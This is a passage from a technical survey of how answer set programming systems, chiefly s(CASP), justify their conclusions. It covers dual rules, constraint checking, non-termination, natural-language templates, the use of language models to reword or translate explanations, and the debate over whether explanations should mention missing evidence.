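In the second program, p needs q, q needs `not r`, and the dual rule for r makes `not r` depend on `not p`. A proof of p would therefore have to include a proof that p is false, so s(CASP) backtracks.

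In the third program, p depends on `not q`, which depends on p, and {p} is an answer set. The query `?- q.` succeeds in the same way, with the answer set {q}. How much such an assumption explains is debatable, but the mark at least shows where the proof relies on one.

Eiter and colleagues ran s(CASP) on the five-line donkey program and asked about `sold(d)`. Written as a tree, the justification is:

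```
sold(d)
|- donkey(d)
|- old(d)
|  |- donkey(d)        (already proved)
|  `- age(d,25)
`- not musician(d)
   |- donkey(d)        (already proved)
   `- sold(d)          (assumed)
```

xASP2 and off-line justifications cut this circle at `musician(d)`. s(CASP) follows it one step further and assumes the sale, which is the very thing the user asked about. The tree also lists `donkey(d)` as a reason for `not musician(d)`, although being a donkey is a condition for joining the band. It appears there only because the dual rules repeat earlier premises.

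### Checking the constraints

The rest of the program might contradict a proof of the query, so the compiler collects all constraints in one extra goal, which s(CASP) has to prove after the query. Both proofs are part of the justification. Checking the constraints last can waste effort on candidates that were inconsistent from the start, so *Towards Dynamic Consistency Checking in Goal-directed Predicate Answer Set Programming* (2021) proposes checking them during the proof instead.

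Arias and colleagues add a constraint to the opera program. Bob's best friend visits with her baby on Tuesday, and Bob does not take babies to the opera:

```
baby(tuesday).
:- baby(D), opera(D).
```

The compiler turns the constraint into a `forall` goal, which requires that for every D, either the baby does not come on D, or it comes and Bob is not at the opera. The first option holds for every value other than `tuesday`. For Tuesday, s(CASP) has to prove `not opera(tuesday)`, which it derives from `home(tuesday)`, again through an assumed circle. This removes Tuesday from the query's answer, which is now `A \= monday, A \= tuesday`.

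The s(CASP) compiler also adds checks that are not written as constraints in the program. For classical negation, it adds the same condition as clingo. It also adds a check for rules like `r :- not r.`, which no answer set can satisfy unless another rule derives r. If a program consists of this rule and the pair `p :- not q.` and `q :- not p.`, every query fails, even one about p. Without the added check, s(CASP) would prove p without evaluating r. *Complex Autonomous UAV Task Execution and Decision-Making With s(CASP)* (2026) applies the system to drones and uses constraints for safety, excluding every answer set in which the drone is at an unsafe location.

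The justification shows that the answer satisfies the constraints, but not that a constraint made the answer necessary. For example, under the ban on musicians over 21, s(CASP) proves `not musician(d)` through the circle with the sale, as it would without the ban. It then shows in one step that the ban is satisfied, since the donkey is not a musician. The proof does not use the limit of 21. xASP2, in contrast, gives the ban as the reason why the donkey is not in the band.

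### Partial answer sets and Peter's eyes

An s(CASP) answer contains only the atoms and negative statements that the proof needs. Arias and colleagues call this a partial stable model, or partial answer set. For the opera query, it contains `opera(A)` and `not home(A)` for any A other than `monday`. It is part of at least one full answer set, but only if full answer sets may include individuals that the program does not name.

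A larger example is the program about Peter, the short-sighted student whose doctor would have preferred laser surgery. The query `?- intraocularLens.` asks whether the program recommends implanting a lens, and s(CASP) returns this proof:

```
intraocularLens
|- correctiveLens
|  |- shortSighted
|  `- not laserSurgery
|     |- shortSighted          (already proved)
|     `- tightOnMoney
|        |- student
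|        `- not richParents
|- not glasses
|  |- correctiveLens           (already proved)
|  `- caresPracticality
|     `- likesSports
`- not contactLens
   |- correctiveLens           (already proved)
   `- afraidToTouchEyes
```

The proof covers the rejected treatments as well as the recommended one, because the program recommends the implant only if laser surgery, glasses and contact lenses are all unsuitable. A doctor can check each rejection separately. As in the donkey example, the repeated premises are misleading if read as reasons. For example, `shortSighted` appears under `not laserSurgery`, although short-sightedness would make Peter a candidate for laser surgery.

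The LABAS justification contains both reasons against surgery, Peter's lack of money and the corrective lenses, but s(CASP) gives only the first. The dual rules for surgery explain why:

```
not laserSurgery :- not shortSighted.
not laserSurgery :- shortSighted, tightOnMoney.
not laserSurgery :- shortSighted, not tightOnMoney, correctiveLens.
```

The third rule requires that Peter is not short of money, so it cannot give a second proof. Arias and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the number of justifications can otherwise grow exponentially with the size of the program. They suggest offering an option to show all of them.

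Here, s(CASP) gives the more useful of the two reasons, since the one about corrective lenses is circular, but this depends on the order in which the programmer wrote the premises. The original rule for surgery lists `not tightOnMoney` before `not correctiveLens`. If we swap the two, the answer sets stay the same, but the second dual rule becomes `not laserSurgery :- shortSighted, correctiveLens.` The system is already proving `correctiveLens` when it reaches this rule, so it accepts the circular proof and reports that Peter is not having surgery because he is assumed to be getting corrective lenses. Asking for another proof would not give the doctor the reason about money, because the third dual rule would now require `not correctiveLens`, which contradicts what the system is trying to prove.

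The order of whole rules also affects which proof comes first, because s(CASP) tries rules in the order in which they appear. Suppose someone asks `?- not opera(monday).` The obvious reason is the fact that Bob stays at home on Monday, but the general rule for `home` comes before that fact. The first proof is therefore that Bob is at home because he is assumed not to be at the opera. The fact appears only if the user asks for a second proof.

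### The Physician Advisory System

The largest test in the 2020 paper uses the Physician Advisory System, a program that recommends treatments for chronic heart failure. One module contains general patterns of medical reasoning, another encodes about 80 pages of guidelines, and a third contains the patient's history, diagnoses and measurements.

Arias and colleagues asked the system why it had chosen ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart medication, for a particular patient. The justification, which s(CASP) can also print in English, combines several kinds of reason:

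- The patient has stage C heart failure with a reduced ejection fraction, meaning that the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. The measured value is 0.35.
- The program has no evidence of danger, since it contains no record of angioedema (a type of swelling) or of a pregnancy.
- ACE inhibitors go together with diuretics, which the system has also chosen.
- Two other types of medication are incompatible with ACE inhibitors, and the system has discarded them.

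For the same choice, xclingo prints a single chain from the treatment through the diagnosis to the measurement. The chain leaves out the possible dangers and the discarded medications, because those enter the rules through default negation. These are among the most important things for a doctor to check before prescribing the drug.

Without justifications, the query took 340 milliseconds. Adding a short justification in plain text made it 6% slower, and adding the complete proof as an English web page made it 15% slower, the largest increase in the test. The slowdown is small because s(CASP) has already found the proof and only has to print it.

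s(CASP) took 0.35 seconds and xclingo took 1 minute 53 seconds, about 320 times as long. However, the program has 1,024 answer sets for this query, because treatments unrelated to it can be chosen or not. xclingo explained the chosen and discarded treatments in all of them, taking an average of about 0.11 seconds per answer set, while s(CASP) produced one partial answer set that leaves the unrelated treatments open.

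The test also used the older, 2020 version of xclingo, which could not stop after one explanation. The times therefore show how much work s(CASP) avoids when someone wants one reason for one conclusion, but they do not show that it would be faster for someone who needs complete solutions, such as the planner who assigns every employee at the port to a team.

Other speed comparisons also depend on the task. In the 2018 paper, s(CASP) solved the eight-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle in 1.5 seconds, and clingo took 54 seconds. The s(CASP) program contained the well-known procedure for solving the puzzle, while the clingo program searched through possible plans.

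### Missing language features

s(CASP) has no built-in support for disjunction, choice rules, aggregates or weak constraints, according to Eiter and colleagues. Programmers can get around some of these gaps by rewriting their programs.

As in the rewriting recommended for xASP2, a choice rule becomes a pair of rules, each of which applies only when the other does not. Tudor and colleagues describe a shortcut, `#abducible p.`, which adds the rules `p :- not neg_p.` and `neg_p :- not p.` to the program. The justification then shows the choice as an assumption.

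Disjunction is harder to translate. The rule `sold(D) ; musician(D) :- donkey(D).` also becomes a pair of blocking rules, and the solutions in the donkey example stay the same. But this simple rewriting does not always work, since it leaves the program "a or b", "a if b" and "b if a" without any answer set. Arias and colleagues refer to a more elaborate translation that covers disjunctive programs in general.

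Instead of using an aggregate, a programmer can write rules that process the items one at a time. The 2018 paper does this for a travelling salesman who has to visit four cities and return. Its rules add up the distances along the route, and a query for routes shorter than 10 finds one of length 6.1. The distances can be fractions or ranges, such as "between 8 and 10.5", which clingo's aggregates cannot handle. A limit in the query can also partly replace a weak constraint, but the user has to lower it step by step to find the shortest route.

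### Proofs that never end

A more serious limit is that a backward search can go on forever, whereas a solver that grounds the program first has a finite set of candidates to search. When the search does not end, the user gets neither an answer nor an explanation, and cannot tell an endless search from a slow one.

Some endless searches come from circles without negation. The following program defines the natural numbers:

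```
nat(0).
nat(X) :- nat(Y), X is Y+1.
```

The query `?- nat(X).` has infinitely many answers, but s(ASP) returned only 0 because it treated the call to `nat(Y)` as a repetition of the query and made it fail. Missing answers are especially harmful in a system with negation, because when the system fails to prove a true atom, the atom's negation can look true. In 2018, Arias and colleagues limited this failure to calls that are exactly equal to an earlier call, so s(CASP) can go on to 1, 2 and so on without end.

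The problem is most acute in programs about continuous time. Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming*, studied it in the event calculus, a formalism for describing how events change the world. In one of their examples, a bank charges a single fee of 10 when an account's balance drops below 1,000. A withdrawal at time 20 reduces the balance to 500. Under the rules of the event calculus, the new balance holds at every moment after 20, but not at 20 itself.

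The bank should charge the fee at the first moment after time 20, but no such moment exists, because there is always an earlier one. To prove that the bank charges the fee at a given time, s(CASP) has to prove that the bank has not already charged it. It therefore checks an earlier time, then a still earlier one, and so on without end. Even a query about the balance at time 5, long before the withdrawal, never finishes.

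A version of s(CASP) released in June 2025 added an option, `--zeno_halt`, that detects such a chain of ever earlier events, stops the search and warns the user. The programmer still has to change the program. Vašíček and colleagues suggest charging the fee after a tiny fixed delay, or at the same instant as the withdrawal.

In the bank example, the description itself is at fault. But s(CASP) also fails to terminate in an example where a light fades in until it reaches a brightness of 10, which happens at a definite time. Reaching full brightness triggers an event that ends the fading and sets the brightness to 10. When s(CASP) searches for a reason why the brightness is 10, it considers this event, which is itself triggered by the brightness being 10. The programmer can fix this by restricting the search to the fading process, but must understand how the proof search works to do so. Answer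 set programming is attractive partly because programmers can usually ignore such matters.

Vašíček (2025), in *Early Validation of High-level Requirements on Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes using s(CASP) to check the specification of a pump that gives patients pain medication. The check showed that the pump could deliver an overdose in certain situations because a requirement was missing. But Vašíček calls non-termination the main issue limiting s(CASP), and reports that its running time grows exponentially with the number of events, even when it stores intermediate results.

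The later *Event Calculus Meets Hybrid ASP* (Vašíček, Arias and colleagues, 2026) translates the event calculus for extensions of clingo that leave numerical conditions to a separate solver, and tests the translation on more than 30 problems. It describes s(CASP) as an academic prototype that lacks the optimised performance of clingo. Arias and Gupta, who co-wrote the paper, are among the developers of s(CASP). The new method finds a solution whenever one exists. If there is none, it keeps trying longer sequences of events until it reaches a maximum set by the user. Moving away from s(CASP) gives up its main advantage for explanation, because the clingo-based solvers return answer sets without a proof that explains them.

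Other researchers are trying to make s(CASP) itself faster. Much of the running time goes into `forall`. After each partial answer, the system has to check the values that the answer does not cover, and an answer with n conditions can leave up to 2^n − 1 combinations to examine. In *An Approach to the Abstract Interpretation of Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming*, Jurjo-Rivas, Gupta and colleagues (2026) analyse the program beforehand to find which variables can affect each other, so that the system can treat unrelated variables separately. This cut the running time of a program about a water tap from 263 seconds to 1 second, but for one graph-colouring program the time rose from 0.8 to 9 seconds, and the system returned 30 answers instead of 3.

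In the same experiments, the existing version of `forall` gave a wrong result on one test program, while the new version gave the right one. The existing version assumes that all the variables belong to one connected group and does not support rules in which they form separate groups. Proofs of negative statements often depend on `forall`, so an error there can produce a justification that looks complete but is wrong.

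## Turning a justification into ordinary language

The manager of the band has little use for `not musician(d)`, and still less for the dual rules behind it. s(CASP) can print its proofs as English sentences. Arias and colleagues gave each kind of node in a proof, and each link between nodes, a fixed piece of text:

| In the proof | In the text |
|---|---|
| `old(d)` | 'old' holds (for d) |
| `not old(d)` | there is no evidence that 'old' holds (for d) |
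| `-old(d)` | it is not the case that 'old' holds (for d) |
| `:-` | because |
| a comma between premises | and |
| a circle that the system accepts | it is assumed that … |
| a statement that it has proved before | …, justified above |

### Fixed patterns and written ones

The fixed patterns suit any program because they copy the name of a predicate without interpreting it. The result is stiff, so programmers can replace the patterns with sentences of their own, using the directive `#pred`. Five lines are enough for the donkey:

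```
#pred sold(D)     :: 'the manager sells @(D:donkey)'.
#pred donkey(D)   :: '@(D) is a donkey'.
#pred old(D)      :: '@(D) is old'.
#pred age(D,A)    :: '@(D) is @(A) years old'.
#pred musician(D) :: '@(D) plays in the band'.
```

The mark `@(D)` shows where the value of D goes, and a word after a colon gives the kind of thing the value is. In the table below, the middle column shows what s(CASP) printed when Eiter and colleagues asked about the sale, and the right column shows what the five patterns would produce. The numbers replace the indentation.

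| Step | Fixed patterns | Written patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 'sold' holds (for d), because | the manager sells the donkey d, because |
| 1.1 | 'donkey' holds (for d), and | d is a donkey, and |
| 1.2 | 'old' holds (for d), because | d is old, because |
| 1.2.1 | 'donkey' holds (for d), justified above, and | d is a donkey, justified above, and |
| 1.2.2 | 'age' holds (for d, and 25) | d is 25 years old |
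| 1.3 | there is no evidence that 'musician' holds (for d), because | there is no evidence that d plays in the band, because |
| 1.3.1 | 'donkey' holds (for d), justified above, and | d is a donkey, justified above, and |
| 1.3.2 | it is assumed that 'sold' holds (for d) | it is assumed that the manager sells the donkey d |

The five patterns don't cover `not musician(D)`, so s(CASP) puts its standard phrase "there is no evidence that" before the sentence for `musician(D)`. A programmer can also write a separate sentence for the negated statement. In the example of Bob and the opera, Arias and colleagues replace "there is no evidence that 'home' holds" with "Bob does not stay at home". This reads better, but the reader no longer learns that the statement is based on a lack of evidence.

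When a proof leaves a variable open, the text has to describe a range of values. If a pattern contains `@(D:day)`, s(CASP) prints "the day monday" for a fixed value and "a day D not equal monday" for a restricted one. SWI-Prolog has its own version of s(CASP), and one of its automatic tests checks that the printed text is "p holds for any number greater than 3". According to the SWI-Prolog documentation, a query in that version returns sentences instead of the bare tree if it begins with `??-+` instead of `?-+`.

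When several patterns fit a statement, s(CASP) uses the first. The heart failure program has a special sentence for `is(pregnancy)` above a general pattern that prints "the patient is" followed by the value. If the programmer swapped the two, the text would read "the patient is pregnancy", which is an easy mistake to notice.

The same patterns can translate the program itself. A rule has the same form as a step in a proof, so s(CASP) only has to print `:-` as "if" instead of "because". Line 2 of the donkey program comes out roughly as follows:

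- With fixed patterns: 'musician' holds (for D), if 'donkey' holds (for D), and there is no evidence that 'sold' holds (for D).
- With written patterns: D plays in the band, if D is a donkey, and there is no evidence that the manager sells D, a donkey.

The manager can therefore check whether the program matches the band's policy before anyone runs it.

*On the Translation of ASP Rules to (Controlled) Natural Language Sentences*, by Caruso, Dodaro and colleagues, presents ASP2CNL, a tool that translates rules into controlled English, a small part of English with a fixed grammar. The tool also covers disjunction, choice rules, aggregates and weak constraints, which s(CASP) lacks. Constraints begin with "It is prohibited that", and ordinary rules follow the scheme "Whenever there is … then we must have …". Line 2 would become something like "Whenever there is a donkey with id D, whenever there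 is not a sold with id D then we must have a musician with id D". Default negation becomes "there is not", with no mention of evidence.

### How much of the proof to print

The donkey's proof is eight lines long, and the English explanation for the heart patient is 25. s(CASP) lets the user set the level of detail to short, mid or long. The `neg` option adds statements with default negation to the short or mid level.

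Suppose the donkey program contains the line `#show sold/1, age/2.`, which selects the predicates to display, and no written patterns. Each setting then keeps the following reasons for the sale:

| Reason | short | mid | mid with `neg` | long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `age(d,25)` | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| `donkey(d)` and `old(d)` | no | yes | yes | yes |
| `not musician(d)` | no | no | yes | yes |
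| the comparison 25 > 10 | no | no | no | yes |
| the compiler's helper predicates | no | no | no | yes |

The eight-line text above corresponds to mid with `neg`. Without `neg`, the band disappears, leaving the reasons that xclingo would find. For the heart patient, mid without `neg` would remove the statements that there is no evidence of angioedema or pregnancy, so `neg` is best left on when the reader has to act on the answer.

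At the short level, only the donkey's age is left as a reason for the sale. Adding `neg` doesn't bring back the band, because the option only adds negated forms of the displayed predicates, and `musician` is not one of them.

In English output, the short explanation also includes statements that the programmer has written a sentence for, even if `#show` doesn't list them. Writing a sentence for `old` therefore puts that category back into the short explanation.

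### A valid proof in the wrong words

The patterns cannot change the order of the argument, whatever the program and whoever writes them. Each statement in the proof becomes one sentence, and each "because" links a conclusion to its premises. A reader can therefore tell from the text which premises support which conclusion, except where the detail level hides them.

The method guarantees nothing about the sentences themselves. To the system, `musician` is a string of letters, and renaming it `p7` throughout the program would leave the solutions as they were. Only people know that `musician(d)` is supposed to mean that d plays in the band, and s(CASP) has no way to check whether a pattern says so. Suppose the programmer goes by the name of the predicate and writes:

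```
#pred musician(D) :: '@(D) can play an instrument'.
```

The proof of the sale is unchanged and still valid, but its main steps now read: "the manager sells the donkey d, because d is old, and there is no evidence that d can play an instrument". This explanation is fluent and plausible but false, because the program contains nothing about what d can play, and `musician(d)` only records that the manager keeps d in the band. Someone who wanted to save the donkey might pay for music lessons, which would not prevent the sale.

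Translating the rules can expose this error. With the wrong pattern, line 2 becomes "D can play an instrument, if D is a donkey, and there is no evidence that the manager sells D", which is absurd. Facts are harder to check this way because no rule defines them. If the pattern for `age` used "months" instead of "years", the explanation would be that d is old because it is 25 months old. Under the translated line 3, a donkey would count as old at more than 10 months, which is odd but not absurd, so only someone who knows donkeys or the data would object.

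A pattern can also add a claim without containing an obvious mistake. Arias and colleagues print the answer to the opera query as "Bob goes to the opera on a day A not equal monday". The word "day" comes entirely from the pattern, since the program's answer also covers values that are not days. The pattern matches what the programmer meant and the program is too loose, but the reader sees only the sentence, which doesn't show the difference.

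### Language models as editors

Text from templates is repetitive. A language model can rewrite it as something people would rather read, but may also change its meaning.

Alviano, Capalbo and Piccolo (2026), in *A Map–Summarize Framework for Answer Set Verbalization*, tested this on explanations of Sudoku puzzles. The explanations came from UCOREXPLAIN, a tool that looks for a small set of rules from which an atom's truth or falsity follows and returns the derivation as a graph. A typical result explains that a cell cannot hold a 2 because another cell in the row already does. The study compared two ways of wording such graphs:

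- **Templates first:** templates turn each fact in the graph into a sentence, and the model condenses these sentences into a short text.
- **Descriptions only:** the model receives the raw facts, together with a description of each predicate, and writes the text directly.

Both used Mistral 3, an open model with 24 billion parameters. Seven ASP researchers rated texts for 15 explanations without knowing which method had produced each text.

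| Rating | Templates first | Descriptions only |
|---|---|---|
| Logically correct | 92% | 82% |
| Unclear whether correct | 6% | 11% |
| Incorrect | 2% | 7% |
| Supported by the facts in the graph | 79% | 73% |
| Clarity, from 1 to 5 | 3.78 | 3.41 |
| Preferred | 46% | 28% |

The templates helped on every measure. With both methods, however, more texts were correct than were supported by the graph. One possible explanation is that the model can use general information about Sudoku to give a true reason that the graph doesn't contain. Such a text would explain the puzzle well but not the program's reasoning. The experts also agreed less about support than about correctness. The sample is small and covers one kind of puzzle.

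In a second test, Alviano and colleagues had eight open models describe structured requests to a fashion shop. When the models received only the raw facts, they often left out important values. Using templates and then calling the model once gave the best scores with Mistral 3. This method took 67 seconds, compared with 309 seconds for one that called the model separately for each predicate.

Caruso and colleagues used a similar order for rules. ASP2CNL first produces controlled English, and a second tool, CNL2NL, asks a language model to put each sentence into everyday language. Three outside experts compared the results with direct translations of the ASP code by the same model, again without knowing which was which. None of them marked a translation of the two graph-colouring rules as wrong. For the other four problems, the table gives the share of rules that each expert did mark as wrong:

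| Problem | Rules | Direct translation | Through controlled English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian path | 5 | 40%, 40%, 40% | 40%, 20%, 20% |
| Towers of Hanoi | 17 | 29%, 53%, 12% | 41%, 24%, 35% |
| Chemotherapy scheduling | 11 | 45%, 73%, 64% | 18%, 27%, 45% |
| Nurse scheduling | 19 | 37%, 26%, 63% | 21%, 0%, 0% |

The intermediate step helped most with the two scheduling problems, which ChatGPT was less likely to have seen in training. For the Towers of Hanoi, two of the three experts found that it made the translations worse. These rates are weak evidence about current models, because the study used the long-outdated ChatGPT 3.5. The experts' disagreement is still informative. Of the same 19 direct translations, one expert judged about a quarter wrong and another almost two thirds.

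Such an error can be small. In one of the paper's examples, a rule for colouring a graph gives every node exactly one colour. When the translation went through controlled English first, the model wrote "Each node X can be assigned only one color", which permits a node with no colour. The direct translation, that each node "must be assigned exactly one color", was closer to the rule.

### Language models between the user and the solver

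A language model can also translate the user's question. *Explanations for Guess-and-Check ASP Encodings Using an LLM* (Geibinger, Kaminski and Oetsch, 2024) proposed this for programs that guess a candidate solution and then check it against constraints. Eiter and colleagues, who call the work preliminary, say the model parses the question and later puts a minimal unsatisfiable core into words. Such a core is a set of rules that cannot all hold together but could if any one were dropped.

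Suppose the band bars musicians over 21 and the manager asks why the donkey isn't in the band. Such a system could require `musician(d)`, where `d` is the donkey, and find that no solution remains. The core would contain the ban and the donkey's age, and the model might write: "The band takes no musicians over 21, and d is 25."

The language model can make mistakes both when it interprets the question and when it words the answer. The manager may want to know why the donkey isn't in the band under the current plan, or whether it could have joined under any plan. If the model picks the wrong reading, the manager gets a correct answer to a different question. A core also constrains the wording of the answer less than a proof tree does. It is only a set of rules, so the model has to work out how they conflict and in what order to present them.

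*Bridging Language Models and Symbolic Solvers via the Model Context Protocol* (Szeider, 2025) presents a more general connection between language models and solvers. The Model Context Protocol is a standard interface through which language models call outside programs. With Szeider's MCP Solver, a model reads a problem in English and builds a formal version by adding, replacing or deleting one item at a time. The server checks the code after each change and returns precise error messages. Once the solver has finished, a second agent reviews the result. This agent receives only the problem, the formal version and the solution, so the earlier conversation cannot affect its review.

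Szeider ran 20 problems five times each with Claude Sonnet 4. The reviewer accepted all 100 results, and Szeider confirmed by hand that they were correct. For the four problems that had no solution, the reviewer had to check that the model had not made the problem unsolvable by adding a constraint of its own.

These tests used other kinds of solver, and support for ASP was only planned. The project's description, reproduced on Glama's *MCP Solver* page, now lists a mode for clingo, along with a warning that the software is a prototype. That mode gives the model access to answer sets, but the description doesn't mention justifications. If the user asks why the manager sells the donkey, the model has to work out a reason from the program or call a separate explanation tool. The 100 correct results were solutions, so they don't show how reliable such a reason would be.

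Other systems use a language model to produce the solver's input. In Grillo's *LLMASP*, the language model extracts facts from a text, a solver reasons with them, and the language model puts the results into words. A formal grammar restricts the form of the extracted facts but doesn't ensure that they are true. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) have the language model write ASP programs from descriptions in ordinary language and correct its own mistakes.

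One reason for leaving the reasoning to a solver was that language models used to be bad at it. *Can LLMs Solve ASP Problems?* (Ren, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 14 models tested did fairly well at checking a proposed answer set but struggled to compute one. That result is dated, and a better reason today is that an explanation tool can produce a justification from the solver's result, which someone can then use to check the ordinary-language text.

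### Disease diagnosis with machine-written rules

*A Proof-of-Concept for Explainable Disease Diagnosis Using Large Language Models* (Gemou and Lamprou, 2025) describes a prototype called McCoy. A language model reads medical literature and writes ASP rules that connect symptoms with diseases. The solver clingo applies these rules to a patient's symptoms, and xclingo prints the reasons for the diagnosis, so the explanation comes from the logic program rather than directly from the language model.

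When Gemou and Lamprou asked only for a program that diagnoses pneumonia, the model failed to break the diagnosis down into separate rules. In an improved prompt, they prescribed the form of the rules and asked for alternative diagnoses and links between symptoms. The program also contains a choice rule that can add symptoms missing from a patient's record, with a penalty for each, and a constraint that requires at least one diagnosis.

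On a public data set, McCoy's diagnosis matched the recorded one in 95% of cases of chickenpox and 100% of cases of pneumonia and the common cold. These figures measure the diagnoses. Gemou and Lamprou report no comparison of the rules with the medical texts, and their own example of an explanation suggests that one would be worthwhile. Shortened to a single branch, it looks like this:

```
diagnosis(chickenpox)
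`- has(high_fever)
   `- has(mild_fever)
      `- has(loss_of_appetite)
```

According to this branch, the patient has a high fever because of a mild fever, and a mild fever because of a loss of appetite. The program contains links between these symptoms, so xclingo reports the derivation correctly. But a loss of appetite doesn't establish that someone has a fever, let alone a high one.

A template would make this harder to spot. The program uses `has` both for symptoms in the patient's record and for symptoms it has inferred, so a template such as "the patient has a high fever" would present an inference as a finding. Separate predicates for observed and inferred symptoms would allow the text to distinguish them. Gemou and Lamprou note that the printed reasons can help find flaws in the knowledge base, and a doctor who read this branch would probably find a flaw.

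### "No evidence that the patient is pregnant"

The s(CASP) explanation for the heart patient includes the sentence "there is no evidence that the patient is pregnant". The node behind this sentence is the default negation `not pregnant`, written here with a simplified atom.

Suppose the hospital has a language model shorten the explanation for busy doctors. The phrase "there is no evidence that" occurs many times and looks like padding, so the model could cut it and write "The patient is not pregnant." In the program's notation, this is `-pregnant`, which would need its own support, such as a recorded negative test. The proof contains no node for `-pregnant`. The record may contain nothing about a pregnancy because nobody asked.

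Even if the rest of the explanation stays the same, the new sentence removes the reason the original gave a doctor to ask the patient before prescribing the drug. It also leaves out patients who are planning a pregnancy, whom the pattern in the program covers.

The Sudoku ratings cannot show how often a language model would mistakenly turn "no evidence that" into "not", because the two are equivalent in a solved Sudoku. If there is no evidence that a cell contains a 2, it doesn't contain one. In the pipeline of Caruso and colleagues, the controlled English already uses "there is not", so the distinction is lost before the language model starts. A programmer can make the same mistake without a model by writing the pattern "the patient is not pregnant" for `not pregnant`, much as Arias and colleagues did with Bob's evening at home.

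A hospital could guard against the error by having software translate each sentence of the new text back into a statement of the program and compare it with the proof. "The patient is not pregnant" would translate to `-pregnant`, which doesn't match the proof. A cruder but safer method is to let the model rewrite only the positive statements and print every sentence about missing evidence exactly as the template produced it.

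## What an explanation of a negative conclusion can and cannot show

Researchers disagree about whether sentences about missing evidence belong in an explanation. s(CASP) includes them, a practice Arias and colleagues defend with the example of the heart patient. xclingo leaves them out on principle, and Cabalar and Muñiz defend that choice with the example of an electric light.

### Two arguments about absent things

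The argument for showing negative premises runs as follows:

1. Many practical rules have exceptions, and apply only when something else is not the case.
2. A conclusion drawn from such a rule depends on the absence of its exceptions.
3. The person who acts on the conclusion may know of an exception that the program doesn't know about.
4. The explanation should therefore name the absent exceptions, so that this person can check them.

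Arias and colleagues do not state the third step, but their argument depends on it. A doctor has a reason to double-check the program's conclusion that a patient is not pregnant only if that conclusion could be wrong.

Fandinno and Schulz add a different reason, using the example of Peter, a short-sighted student. The recommendation of a lens implant leads back to Peter's short-sightedness if we trace only the positive premises, but so do glasses, contact lenses and laser surgery. The negative premises distinguish the recommended treatment from the rejected ones, and Schulz and Toni point out that this matters most when the doctor had planned a treatment that was rejected.

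Cabalar and Muñiz argue in the other direction:

1. An explanation of an answer set should report what holds in it.
2. To explain why an exception is absent, one has to go through every way in which it could have arisen.
3. There may be many such ways, and none of them happened.
4. If things could have been different, this will appear in another answer set.

Ordinary speech partly supports leaving out exceptions that didn't occur. Fandinno and Schulz add exceptions, such as wet gunpowder and a bulletproof vest, to the story of Suzy, who shoots Billy. It would be strange to say that Billy died because the gunpowder wasn't wet. They cite Hitchcock and Knobe, who argued in 2009 that people ordinarily think of causes as departures from what is normal. Dry gunpowder is normal, so people don't usually mention it as a cause.

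### The light and the generator

This is the program that Cabalar and Muñiz use, with `ab` short for "abnormal":

```
1   switch.
2   light :- switch, not ab.
3   ab    :- blown_fuse.
4   ab    :- broken_bulb.
5   ab    :- blackout, not generator.
```

The only answer set is {switch, light}. Its support graph has a single arrow, from `switch` to `light`, which means the light is on because someone turned on the switch.

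According to Cabalar and Muñiz, adding negative reasons would produce two explanations. The first is that there is no blown fuse, no broken bulb and no blackout. The second replaces "no blackout" with a doubly negative dependence on the generator, meaning that nothing prevents having a generator, although there isn't one.

The second explanation is a mistake. The generator is absent from the answer set, so `not generator` is true, and a true premise can't stop a rule from applying. Line 5 fails only because `blackout` is false. In an off-line justification, an atom can block a rule only if it is false and the rule requires it, or true and the rule forbids it, and `generator` is neither. The dual rules of s(CASP) also lead to this result, since they give two ways for line 5 to fail, "no blackout" and "a blackout and a generator", and only the first holds here.

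Why-not provenance comes closest to what Cabalar and Muñiz describe. It lists adding the fact `generator` as a change that would keep line 5 from applying even in a blackout, but this change is hypothetical and not an actual reason.

The generator does become a reason if we change the facts. The table covers the case where the switch is on and the fuse and the bulb are fine.

| Blackout | Generator | Light | What keeps line 5 from applying |
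|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | on | there is no blackout |
| no | yes | on | there is no blackout; or there is a generator |
| yes | yes | on | there is a generator |
| yes | no | off | nothing |

The second row does have two explanations. The third row is more of a problem for Cabalar and Muñiz. During a blackout, the light is on only because of the generator, yet the support graph connects the light only to the switch. A blackout is not normal, so the argument from ordinary speech favours mentioning the generator. That argument justifies leaving out things that didn't happen, but the generator is running, and xclingo omits it only because it enters the reasoning through a `not`.

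The fourth step of their argument also fails for their own example. The program has only one answer set, so a reader can't look at another to see what a blackout would do. The programmer would first have to add a choice rule such as `{ blackout }.` to the program.

Their objection to the length of such explanations still holds. An explanation of `not ab` needs at least one entry for each rule that could produce `ab`, unless one failed premise blocks several of them. There are three such rules here, but a realistic program might have hundreds. Cabalar and Muñiz compare this to the qualification problem, the old difficulty in artificial intelligence that nobody can list all the exceptions to an everyday rule.

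### Between everything and nothing

Arias and colleagues describe s(CASP) as a compromise. In their view, LABAS may give too much detail because it justifies all negative statements, while causal graphs justify none. s(CASP) justifies only the negative statements that the query needs, and gives one sufficient reason for each. Applied to the light, the methods give these reasons:

| Method | Nothing wrong, no generator | Blackout, generator running |
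|---|---|---|
| xclingo | the switch | the switch |
| s(CASP) | the switch; no blown fuse, no broken bulb, no blackout | the switch; no blown fuse, no broken bulb; a blackout, but also a generator |
| LABAS | the switch; no fault, with no further reason | the switch; no fault, because the generator defeats the argument from the blackout |

In this example, LABAS gives a shorter explanation than s(CASP), although it is supposedly the most detailed method. Its explanation includes an exception only if the program contains an argument for that exception. Without a blackout, no argument for `ab` exists, so the explanation stops at `not ab`. If there is a blackout, such an argument exists, and the explanation also shows what defeats it. Fandinno and Schulz describe the same behaviour in the shooting example. If Billy wears a bulletproof vest but the vest is damaged, the LABAS justification of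 his death includes the damage, but the causal graph doesn't.

This selection seems right for the light, because it leaves out faults that nobody has reason to suspect and includes the one that nearly mattered. It is wrong for the heart patient, because the doctor needs to see possible gaps in the record, and a gap produces no argument. If the record contains nothing about a pregnancy or a history of swelling, the program has no argument that the drug is dangerous, so LABAS would stop at "no danger" without naming the two conditions that the doctor should ask about.

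A programmer can also choose which absences an explanation shows. In s(CASP), listing `pregnant` under `#show` and adding the `neg` option prints the absence of `pregnant` even in a short explanation, while other absences stay hidden. Someone must decide in advance which absences a reader should check, but that is reasonable for a drug with known contraindications.

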